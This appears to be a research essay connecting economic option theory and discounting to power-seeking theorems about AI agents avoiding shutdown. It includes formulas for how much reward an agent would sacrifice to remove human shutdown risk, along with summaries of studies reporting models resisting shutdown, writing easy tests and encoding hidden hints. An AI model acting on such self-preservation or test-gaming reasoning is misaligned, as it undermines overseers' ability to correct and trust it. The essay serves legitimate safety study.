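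Developers could instead give up completeness. Thornley and colleagues have worked on training agents with no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent can still be patient, preferring 101 facts at the next step to 50 now if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases. But no number of later facts would make it prefer a longer life to a shorter one. Thorstad objects that this imposes a high "safety tax" in lost performance. In a simple game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, an agent trained this way should choose at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long game offers. It thus loses the patience that would help it collect more coins, along with the patience that could lead it to resist shutdown.

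### The highest price worth paying

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a formula for how much reward an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. The agent earns a reward of r at every step while it runs and nothing after shutdown. At each step, people shut it down with probability p. The agent can instead take a single action that permanently removes this risk. It loses C and earns nothing during that step, but then earns r at every step forever.

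If the agent accepts the risk, it earns r now and has a 1 − p chance of reaching the next step, where it faces the same situation. The two plans are therefore worth

accept the risk: r/(1 − γ(1−p))

pay to remove it: −C + γr/(1−γ)

Setting them equal gives the highest price worth paying:

C* = r × [γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−p))]

The table gives this price as a multiple of r.

| Discount factor γ | 0.1% risk per step | 1% risk per step | 10% risk per step |
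|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | −0.6 | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.99 | 8.0 | 48.7 | 89.8 |
| 0.999 | 498.7 | 908.0 | 989.1 |

A negative price means that the agent would not remove the risk even if C were zero, because acting uses up a step in which it could have earned r. At a γ of 0.90 and a risk of 1%, a future without the risk is worth 0.83r more, which is less than the r the agent gives up. When C is zero, the agent acts only if γ is above 1/(1+√p), which is equivalent to a discount rate below √p. For a 1% risk, these thresholds are about 0.909 and 10% per step. This limit exists because the action is assumed to take a whole step. If it took no time and cost nothing, any agent with a γ above zero would take it.

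The shutdown risk p at each step acts as extra discounting, like the risk of collapse in McDonald and Siegel's model, so the weight on a reward t steps away is γ^t × (1−p)^t. Tannira and Bettencourt treat such hazards as one of three sources of discounting, along with impatience and changes in the standard agents use to judge a reward, such as inflation. With a γ of 0.99 and a 1% risk, the effective discount rate is about 2% per step, and removing the risk halves it. With a γ of 0.90, removing the risk lowers the rate only from 12.2% to 11.1%, so the agent gains little.

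A future with a 1% risk of shutdown at every step is worth at most 100r, however patient the agent is. Without that risk, the future's value grows without bound as γ approaches 1, and so does the largest penalty the agent would accept to remove the risk. Saklakov represents an agent that shares human values by making C enormous, but a sufficiently patient agent would accept any finite one-off penalty. With a 1% risk of shutdown, a penalty of 1,000r deters only agents with a γ below about 0.9991. Saklakov also suggests making the agent's reward negative at every step after it escapes human control. That works at any level of patience, because a more patient agent also gives more weight to the continuing loss.

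The formula assumes that running is better for the agent than shutdown. Citing Turner and colleagues, Saklakov says this is true for almost every reward function, but their theorems support only the claim that it tends to be true for most. He also keeps p fixed when he derives how much the agent would give up to avoid shutdown, although people would respond to a threatening agent. In a simple game between an agent and its overseers, he finds a peaceful equilibrium only if the agent would lose by removing human control. Otherwise, overseers who foresee the danger shut it down first. He notes that an agent that expected this would have more reason to act.

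### When the agent gains by waiting

Paying C is an irreversible investment with a lasting return. But in Saklakov's model success is certain, and the cost, the risk and the reward never change, so the agent learns nothing by waiting and gets no better opportunity later. If paying is worthwhile at all, it is therefore best to pay at once, which means the waiting premium is zero and the ordinary present-value rule is correct. For example, if γ is 0.99, p is 1% and C is 40r, paying now is worth 59.0r, paying one step later 58.8r, and never paying 50.3r.

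Even when success is uncertain, the agent should still act either now or never, as long as the odds stay the same. More patient agents accept worse odds. If a failed attempt leads to shutdown and C is zero, an agent facing a 1% risk should act only if its chance of success is at least 88% when γ is 0.95, 51% when it is 0.99 and 9% when it is 0.999.

Delay becomes valuable when the odds improve with time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) analyses a human decision of this kind, when to launch AI far more capable than people, judged only by the interests of those now alive. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, where the patient may die while waiting but a more skilful surgeon may become available. In his model, people face a one-in-40 chance of death each year before the launch and a one-in-1,400 chance each year after a successful one. If a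 launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and this risk falls by 10% a year, the best waiting times are as follows.

| Discount rate | Years to wait if life afterwards is no better | Years to wait if life afterwards is ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 6.0 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 2.4 |

When success brings only a longer life, most of the benefit lies in the distant future. Impatient people give that benefit little weight, so they have less reason to risk the years just ahead and wait longer than patient people do. When success also makes life much better, every year of delay postpones the improvement, so impatient people act sooner than patient people.

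The same reasoning applies to an agent that could try to remove the risk of shutdown while giving up little. If its reward afterwards would be the same as before, a more patient agent should try sooner, even though the odds of success are improving. If the later reward multiplied by the chance of success is greater than the current reward, a more patient agent should wait longer, because it cares less about reaching the higher reward one step sooner and more about its chance of reaching it at all. With no discounting, it should wait while the percentage increase in its chance of success at each step exceeds the risk of shutdown at that step. Bostrom describes a similar rule from an earlier model by Binder.

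Quah and Strulovici's stopping theorem does not settle the matter, because success brings a continuing income.

An agent may also wait to learn how large the risk is. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the agent will find out which at the next step if it is still running, and it can pay 30r to remove the risk with certainty. At a γ of 0.95, the price is too high even if the risk is 2%, so the information is worthless. At 0.99, paying now is worth 69r, but waiting and paying only if the risk turns out to be 2% is worth 84r, a waiting premium of 15r. At 0.999 the premium falls to about 6r, and above roughly 0.9994 it disappears, because the agent's future is so valuable that the expected loss from one more step at an average risk of 1% is greater than the expected gain from an even chance of saving 30r.

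## Tests on trained AI systems

The ideal agent in the theorems has one discount factor that governs all its choices. In a trained system, the discount factor γ is a setting of the training algorithm. It controls how much credit an action gets for rewards that arrive later in the same training episode, and it is not used after training. The finished system may still act patiently or impatiently, but researchers can infer this time preference only from its choices.

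In language models, the discount factor used in training can differ greatly from the time preference the model shows in its choices. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor, γ, to 1, and researchers rarely try other values. This does not make the models perfectly patient. Training often gives a single reward at the end of each answer, and a γ of 1 means that this reward counts in full however long the answer is. Nothing after the end of the episode counts. Each time step is also only one token, which is a word or part of a word. A γ of 0.999 would reduce the reward for a 1,000-token answer to about 37% of its full value, but we could not infer from this whether the model prefers money today to money next year.

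### Small environments with different horizons

Gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the cells of a simple map, make it easy to vary the discount factor γ. In *Summary of the sequence*, Harris calculated the POWER of each cell in a maze for values of γ from 0.01 to 0.99. At low values, POWER is about equally high at every junction, because only the number of neighbouring cells matters. At high values, it is highest near the centre, where no cell is more than seven steps away.

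These maps show the pattern of POWER better than its size, because Harris colours the cells relative to the highest and lowest POWER at each γ. In a 3-by-3 grid with independent uniform rewards, when γ is close to 0, POWER is 5/6 in the centre, where the agent has five choices for its next cell, and 3/4 in a corner, where it has three. As γ approaches 1, both approach 9/10, since the agent can reach the best of the nine cells from anywhere and stay there. The colour scale hides this convergence. Harris also computed optimal policies, so the results describe ideal agents and don't account for the mistakes that trained agents make.

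In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) trained agents by trial and error. In one gridworld, an agent on its way to a goal could irreversibly push a crate into a corner. The agents lost reward for any action that changed how well they could pursue randomly chosen side goals (30 by default). They did best with a discount factor, γ, of about 0.996. At low values, the penalty discouraged almost any movement, and at values closer to 1, the agents needed more experience to learn what the side goals were worth. Because γ affected both the penalty and the agents' patience, the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

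In another of these gridworlds, the same kind of agent disabled its off-switch. The penalty compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable it, so the two seemed almost equally good for the side goals. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) also found that the choice of comparison affected whether agents disabled the switch. Agents penalized for departing from the starting state left it alone, but it was disabled by some agents that were compared with a world in which they had done nothing.

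*MONA* (2025) tests foresight more directly. In its gridworld, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends if a camera detects the box going in. The agent can keep the episode going and collect the reward twice if it first blocks the camera with a second box. An agent that optimized one step at a time, guided by a score for how promising each action looked, pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera.

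The researchers cut off the horizon instead of changing γ, but lowering γ would have a similar effect. Suppose the intended route brings one reward at step 5, while blocking the camera brings one at step 10 and another at step 15. If we ignore the small per-step penalty, the agent should block the camera only when γ is above about 0.91.

*MONA* also varied the horizon in a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. When the reward for passing the tests also reinforced the test-writing step, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When each step received only its own reward, the model did not learn this, although both versions used the same scoring. The result is good evidence that a longer training horizon can cause a model to prepare for later rewards, but in this case the model prepared by cheating, not by avoiding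 shutdown.

Shortening the horizon works only if the immediate reward does not already reflect later results. In a second task, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on it from the summary, which was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality. When the researchers scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. The reward–discount equivalence explains this result, since a reward for reaching a good position can have the same effect as a longer horizon.

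### Discounting within an answer

A few researchers have varied the discount factor γ itself in language models. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, on school mathematics problems with different values of γ. Lower values reliably shortened the answers but sometimes made them less accurate. In the main experiments, discounted models gave shorter answers than undiscounted ones, with equal accuracy. However, the researchers had chosen each γ from the values that did at least as well as no discounting during training.

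*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that with a lower γ on the reward for correct answers, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters switched approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. This resembles Quah and Strulovici's result that a less patient agent stops experimenting sooner. But the model could return to an approach it had abandoned, so giving it up was not irreversible.

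### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Researchers usually measure a trained model's time preference by asking it to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues that such forced choices separate preference from effort, attention and planning. It also recommends checking whether the fitted discount function is stable across contexts.

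*Utility Engineering* (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, a hyperbolic curve implies that it is also indifferent between $1,000 now and $6,000 in five years, whereas a constant discount rate implies $32,000. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better and the constant rate fitted them worse, so a single discount factor γ may describe larger models less well.

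Other tests found much less consistent choices. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a sum today and a larger one of about $25, $55 or $85 later. A consistent chooser should pick the later sum more often as the premium for waiting rises and less often as the delay grows. Most models, including several designed to reason at length, did not follow this pattern. A researcher can still fit a discount rate to such answers, but that rate will not predict the next choice well. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites work by Cedro and colleagues that also found that models differ in how they trade waiting time against money.

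Even when a model chooses consistently between payments, its choices may reflect what it has learned about people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. That implies a discount rate of about 6–8% a week, at which a dollar due in a year would be worth between two and six cents. Asked why it switched, the model referred to how humans usually make such choices. This explanation may not be the real cause of its answer, but the payments and delays were hypothetical. Because no new information arrives during the delay, such questions measure discounting but not the value of flexibility.

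### Shutdown tests

The best-known shutdown test gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models this way, and that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

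Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs with the original instructions, 84% when told in advance to accept shutdown, and 100% when told that shutdown took priority over the problems. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

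In a further test, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even without the clearer instructions. This suggests that they had resisted to finish the task, not to stay available for later ones. A patient agent with longer-term goals would still have lost something by shutting down at that point.

One commenter on the post objected that an obedient model could still have such goals. It might recognize that shutdown would hinder its work but give more weight to a clear instruction. The commenter also expected the motive to strengthen as developers used more reinforcement learning on long tasks. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) offer some evidence about the amount of reinforcement learning, but not about task length. They gave 76 prompts to successive versions of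 OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model with 7 billion parameters, and counted answers that expressed reasoning such as how to evade shutdown or hide unwanted behaviour. The share was 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning, 46% early in reinforcement learning and 12% at the end. The 46% figure is uncertain because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at that stage, compared with 88% at the end.

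Newer models still sometimes resist being shut down. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded software tasks and let seven models check whether each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models resisted 0.8% to 3.6% of the time on average, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any set, 11.7%, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. When Fable 5 had no way to check requests, its rate on one set rose from 0% to 23%. Some of this resistance may be sensible caution, because the models most willing to obey genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with fake ones.

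Biyani and colleagues also varied how far the task had progressed, which comes closest to a test of patience because an impatient agent should care more about finishing when the end is near. Resistance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end on one set of tasks, peaked in the middle on another, and barely changed on the third. These patterns provide little evidence about discounting because the models' suspicion of the requests also changed with where the requests appeared in the conversation, and that position did not measure how much work remained.

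*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied what the agent would lose. In its scenarios, a simulated person leaves the agent to make a decision that could lead to its shutdown, restriction, replacement or retraining. Fifteen models tried to prevent, delay or reverse such outcomes in 26% of episodes overall, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted in about 1% or fewer of Biyani and colleagues' tests, so these rates depend heavily on the situation.

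When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that preserved the agent's settings and data, the share of episodes in which agents blocked the intended outcome fell from 24% to 12%. This fits the idea that agents resist irreversible losses more, but restriction is also a milder loss, which could also explain the drop. Agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes, so preserving themselves was not their only motive. The experiment varied what would be lost but did not vary how much the agents discounted the future.

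### An experiment that would isolate patience

None of these studies varies γ in the training of a large language model and measures whether the model avoids shutdown or keeps its options open. Such an experiment would train several copies of one model on the same long tasks with the same rewards, changing only γ. The discount should apply to each action, such as running a program, rather than to each token; otherwise a low γ would mainly favour short answers. Some tasks should reward early sacrifices, since γ might not affect what the copies learn without them. Researchers should also compare copies with similar success rates, since a model might leave its off-switch alone only because it cannot work out how to disable it.

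The first step is to check whether training changed the copies' time preferences, by having them choose between earlier and later points in unfamiliar games. Researchers could then measure how many points each copy would give up to avoid shutdowns of different lengths. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses a prompt of this kind, in which the highest-scoring choice also brings a shutdown. Its scale runs from zero to the longest shutdown imaginable, but a scale divided into steps would let researchers estimate γ. If an agent earns the same reward at every step while running and nothing while off, the loss from a temporary shutdown as a share of the loss from a permanent one is:

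| Discount factor γ | 1-step shutdown | 20-step shutdown | 200-step shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

An agent that would give up almost as much to avoid a 20-step shutdown as a permanent one is impatient, however strongly it resists both. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem predicts that copies of an agent with a higher discount factor γ will avoid permanent shutdown more often, but it assumes that the copies learn goals during training.

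Two more games could test flexibility without any threat of shutdown. In the earlier choice between a one-off prize and a later gamble, an agent should wait if its γ is above about 0.83. In Dixit and Pindyck's factory example, it should wait only if its γ is between about 0.81 and 0.93. A copy with a γ of 0.99 should therefore wait in the first game but build the factory at once in the second. If it waited in both, it would be keeping its options open even when its patience was a reason to commit.

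## Where the economic and AI frameworks agree and diverge

An investor who postpones building a factory and an AI agent that avoids shutdown both keep more choices available. The investor waits because the factory's future value is uncertain. The agents in the AI theorems already know exactly what they want, so they must keep their options open for a different reason. A single formula connects the two cases and shows where they differ.

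### An agent that will learn its goal later

POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, averages the value of the best policy over many reward functions. It can also be interpreted as the value of a state to an agent that must choose a state now but will learn its goal only on arrival. Such an agent should work out the best it could do from that state under each possible goal, then average the results. That average is the state's POWER, apart from a rescaling and the removal of the state's own reward.

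Suppose a state offers two lasting choices, whose rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that had to commit to one of them before learning its goal would get 1/2 per step on average. If it can choose afterwards, it gets the larger reward, which averages 2/3. The gain from choosing later is

value of flexibility = E[max] − max E = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per step

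where E[max] is the average of the larger reward and max E is the larger of the two average rewards. This is the formula for quasi-option value without the discount factor. The planner in the valley example learns what the land is worth, while this agent learns what it wants.

Economists have a theory of this kind of uncertainty too. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a menu of options now and pick one item from it later. Someone booking a restaurant for next week may prefer one that serves both fish and steak to one that serves just one of them, because they don't yet know which they will want. Kreps showed that, under certain conditions, people who like larger menus choose as if they had a list of possible future tastes and added up the value of the best item under each. POWER has the same form, with states in place of menus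 and reward functions in place of tastes.

### Agents that already know what they want

In the formula, flexibility has zero value for an agent that knows its goal. If the two rewards are 0.8 and 0.3, the agent will choose 0.8 whether it decides now or later, and it would lose nothing if someone removed the 0.3 option. Turner and colleagues point out that their results still apply when the reward function is known. The theorems show that the best path leads to the larger set of outcomes for most goals, which can be true even if no individual agent values having a choice.

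In a small example that separates the two ideas, one action leads to a single final state and another leads to a choice of two. The three states have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that will learn its goal on arrival would give up a reward of as much as 1/6 per step to have the choice.

Consider a large group of agents that already know their goals. Two-thirds like one of the paired states best and would give up an average of 3/8 per step to reach it. The remaining third prefer the single state and would give up an average of 1/4 per step to avoid the pair. Across the whole group, the net amount agents would give up to reach the pair again averages 1/6 per step. But each agent would let someone remove the paired state it likes less and ask nothing in return.

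Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives an example that looks much more like an investment decision. Each day an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If the agent's desires are random, it will probably wait on the first day, because its favourite prize probably comes later. The example has no discounting, but it is easy to add. Suppose the prizes never run out and their values to the agent are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that knows all these values in advance waits on the first day with probability

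γ/2 + γ³/6 + γ⁶/12 + γ¹⁰/20 + …

An agent that learns each prize's value only when that prize is offered should take the first prize worth more than (1 − √(1−γ²))/γ. The next table compares the two.

| Discount factor per day | Chance of waiting on day one if the agent knows every prize | Chance of waiting on day one if it learns each prize's value on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.2% | 26.8% |
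| 0.9 | 64.4% | 62.7% |
| 0.99 | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| 0.999 | 96.1% | 95.6% |

The two kinds of agent wait almost equally often, so an observer who watched only the first day could hardly tell them apart. Quah and Strulovici's stopping theorem applies to both, because the prizes are never negative and do not depend on the discount rate. It implies that an agent that becomes more patient will wait at least as long as before, whatever its desires. This result is stronger than the AI results about patience, which describe only the proportion of goals that favour an action.

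The agents differ when they must give up options. An agent that knows every prize can choose the one it wants and lose nothing by giving up the rest. An agent that learns as it goes values waiting at 0.63 when γ is 0.9. If it had to choose one later prize in advance, its best choice would be tomorrow's, which is worth 0.45 on average. The right to keep looking is therefore worth about 0.18 to this agent.

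### How the assumptions compare

The table sets the standard investment models beside the theorems about MDPs.

| Assumption | Investor | Agent in the AI theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Who is uncertain | The investor, about prices, demand or interest rates | The observer, about the agent's goal |
| What waiting brings | News or a changed price | Possibly news about the world, but none about the goal |
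| Cost of keeping an option | Income lost while waiting | Rewards passed up on the way, which do not matter at γ = 1 |
| Cost of using an option | The unrecoverable cost of the project | Usually none |
| Unit of value | Total value in today's money | A per-step figure, in the case of POWER |
| How cases combine | An average weighted by probability | An average for POWER, a count of goals for optimal actions |
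| Rivals | Present in some models | Absent |
| Discount rate | A market price, a preference or a hazard | A fixed property of the agent |

In the AI theorems, the person trying to predict the agent is the one who is uncertain. That uncertainty matters to an agent's own decisions when it is trying to help someone else. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) proposes that a helper should give another agent more choice when it does not know that agent's goal, and cites the theorems in support. In the example with two rewards, the other agent gets 1/2 per step on average if the helper picks one door to leave open, and 2/3 if it leaves both open. The gain of 1/6 is a reason for the helper to leave both open, as it is for an investor who expects to learn more.

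An agent with a known goal can also hold an ordinary real option if it is uncertain about the world. Suppose an agent wants only coffee. One of two cafés is open, each equally likely, and the agent can find out which at a crossroads. Going straight to one café gives it a 50% chance of coffee, while going to the crossroads first guarantees it. MDPs can represent such cases, including the factory problem. The value of going to the crossroads depends on what this agent will learn there, and we can calculate it without counting other possible goals.

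Keeping options open usually means giving something up. An investor who holds an option forgoes the project's income. Suppose an agent that has yet to learn its goal can either commit at once to a state worth 1/2 per step or spend some steps without reward to reach a choice of two states. A one-step delay is worthwhile if γ is above 0.75, a ten-step delay if it is above 0.972, and a hundred-step delay if it is above 0.997. In this example, a more patient agent accepts a longer delay to keep its options, as the common claim suggests. At γ = 1 any finite delay is acceptable, which is why the theorems for average-optimal agents can ignore the paths to different outcomes. Gallow notes other drawbacks that these models leave out: choosing among more options takes more thought, and having more options than others can cause resentment.

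A larger difference is that the investor pays to use an option, while the agents in the AI theorems do not pay to enter a final state. McDonald and Siegel's investment threshold is a multiple of the project's cost, so if the project were free, the threshold would be zero and the investor would take it at once. Waiting is valuable because the investor can refuse a project that turns out to be worth less than it costs. The agents gain from being able to pick the best of several outcomes, but they cannot refuse every outcome, because they must always be in some state. A patient investor also saves less by postponing the project's cost, which can lead it to build sooner, and the theorems have no corresponding effect.

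Whether a more patient agent should pay more to keep an option depends on whether the price is a lump sum or a continuing cost. At discount rate ρ, a gain of 1/6 per step is worth 1/(6ρ) in total, so it is worth more to a more patient agent. If keeping the second choice costs a single payment of 5, the agent should pay when its discount rate is below about 3.3%. If it costs 0.1 per step, the agent should pay at any discount rate, because it gains more than it pays at each step. The same distinction mattered for investors choosing between lump-sum and continuing payoffs.

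An investor must weigh the size of possible gains and losses, so it averages over them. Counting how many reward functions favour an action ignores the size of the gain. Suppose nine out of ten equally likely goals favour the left path by 0.01 per step, and the tenth favours the right path by 1. The left path is best for 90% of goals, but an agent that will learn its goal later should go right, which is better by 0.091 on average. This is why the action that leads to more POWER can be best for only a minority of goals.

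Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, observes that standard models of the kind Kreps introduced cannot separate a person's tastes from their beliefs. Doubling every reward under one goal and halving its probability leaves all the averages unchanged. POWER, as an average, therefore depends on how a researcher scales the rewards of different goals as well as on how likely the goals are, a weakness that a count avoids. A person who likes larger menus may also not be averaging at all, since Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that this preference is consistent with extreme pessimism about one's future tastes.

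Tannira and Bettencourt describe the discount rate as a preference in much of economics, but in machine learning as mostly a setting that researchers choose for computational convenience. An investor in a complete market can borrow and lend, so it discounts at the market rate regardless of its own patience. An artificial agent usually has no one to trade with when it wants to exchange reward today for reward tomorrow, so its choices depend on its own discount factor, γ.

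It also matters whether an agent is impatient by preference or because it is in danger. One agent might value a reward 1% less for each step of delay because it prefers earlier rewards, and another because it faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. The two make the same choices as long as the risk stays fixed, but only the second can gain by removing the risk. Developers who made an agent act impatiently by threatening it with frequent shutdown would give it a reason to resist shutdown, whereas training it to care less about later rewards would not.

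### What perfect patience does

The two frameworks differ most as the discount rate approaches zero. In McDonald and Siegel's model, when the project's value has no trend, a lower discount rate makes the investor wait for a higher multiple of the project's cost and makes them less likely to build. With a volatility of 20%, the multiple is about 22 at a discount rate of 0.1%, and at a rate of zero the investor keeps the option forever.

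An average-optimal agent goes to its favourite outcome and stays there. Suppose a hub leads to ten final states with independent uniform rewards. The hub has a POWER of 10/11 and each final state has a POWER of 1/2, but an agent in the hub still moves to its favourite final state and gives up the other nine. The theorems imply that most such agents would have entered the hub instead of going to a single alternative, but not that they would preserve their options after that.

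This difference arises because the value of the investor's project keeps changing and has no ceiling, so a better opportunity is always possible. The agent's rewards are fixed, and once it has reached the best outcome it has nothing to wait for. In the prize game, the agent that learns each prize's value on the day behaves more like the investor. The lowest value it will accept rises from 0.63 at a γ of 0.9 to 0.96 at 0.999, and approaches the highest possible value as γ approaches 1.

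### Dreamland

Thorstad uses a thought experiment to challenge the idea that an agent's behaviour can be inferred from which option leads to more states. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but all it can do there is something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every future available elsewhere. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as the alternatives, for most reward functions and at every discount factor.

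Thorstad argues that either answer to the Dreamland example raises a problem. If agents really would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the dream states are much alike, then the number of states predicts its choices poorly, and the original argument about shutdown also relied on that number.

Option theory supports the second answer because two options are worth more than one only if their payoffs can differ. If the two uniform rewards are always equal, the larger one averages 1/2, and the value of flexibility falls from 1/6 to zero. If they have an 80% chance of being equal and are otherwise independent, flexibility is worth 1/30. If the rewards of the dream states never differ by more than 0.02, having a million of them is worth at most 0.02 per step more than having one.

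Similarity between outcomes affects the count just as much. Suppose a perfectly patient agent can choose between Dreamland and ten outcomes in the outside world. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and all the rewards are independent and uniform, the agent's best outcome is in Dreamland for 99% of reward functions. If all the dream states share one reward, this falls to 9%, the same as for a single shutdown state.

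The theorems therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the names of states carry no information about their rewards. Gallow explicitly assumes a strong form of this, that learning how much an agent desires one outcome reveals nothing about its desire for any other. Tarsney requires only symmetry, meaning that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities in a different order. Symmetry allows correlation, but the correlation must be the same for every pair of outcomes, which rules out the belief that two ways of counting sheep resemble each other more than either resembles curing a disease.

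The shutdown argument still holds if it counts only outcomes that the agent's likely goals would treat differently. For a goal about the outside world, shutdown and Dreamland each offer roughly one outcome, while remaining active may offer many. But this version of the argument needs evidence about the agent's goals. An agent that wants only to finish a particular report may regard every state after that as equally good, in which case it has no reason to avoid shutdown once the report is done. In Google DeepMind's test, the models that complied with shutdown after submitting their answers behaved this way.

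Thorstad also argues that we learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, 18 make one of the crimes the best choice. Adding more crimes to the list would raise this share without making the person any more dangerous. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an intelligent agent that has learned its values in a reasonably well-chosen, if imperfect, environment.

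Defenders of the theorems can reply that the count is only a starting point, meant for cases where training leaves the goal open. Economists face a similar problem when they value an option on a new product, because they cannot estimate its chance of success by listing the ways it could fail. They need data on how similar products have sold. For AI agents, the equivalent would be data on which goals training produces.

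### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that agents tend to seek power, partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, almost every agent will choose it.

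Some agents will also take risks to reach the stronger position. Suppose an agent can achieve 0.6 in its present position and 0.8 in a stronger one, but trying to move may fail and leave it with nothing. It should accept up to a 25% risk of failure. If the extra lotteries are useless for its goal, so that it can achieve 0.6 in both positions, it should accept no risk.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all of them for agents with unknown goals. In a case with ten outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. Which is better depends on how hard the agent is to please:

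| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Independent uniform values | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The bottom row gives averages over many goals. POWER can rank any two positions only after someone chooses a probability distribution over rewards, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking. An investor has the same difficulty comparing an option that limits losses with one that increases the best possible gain, but can estimate the probabilities from prices and knows that the goal is money.

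Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with near certainty could not do much better from any other position, whatever its goal. Most agents would then find power attractive unless it required a large sacrifice or they already expected an excellent outcome. Tarsney thinks this makes the theory more informative if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining such control. If they remain among many competitors of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, the theory may be little help in predicting their behaviour.

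### From keeping options open to disempowering people

None of these rankings shows that an agent would reduce other people's options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But their model contains only one agent, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. In investment models, a rival usually gives a firm a reason to act sooner. An AI agent might likewise act early against people who could restrict it later, but this depends on what those people would do and what the agent would lose by acting.

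Gallow argues that the link between keeping options open and removing people is weak. People may threaten an agent's future choices, but interacting with them also creates choices, so a future without people might offer fewer choices. Gallow does find that agents with random desires are biased towards allowing more choices later, leaving less to chance, and preserving their present desires. But these biases can make an act more likely while leaving it unlikely overall. For example, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

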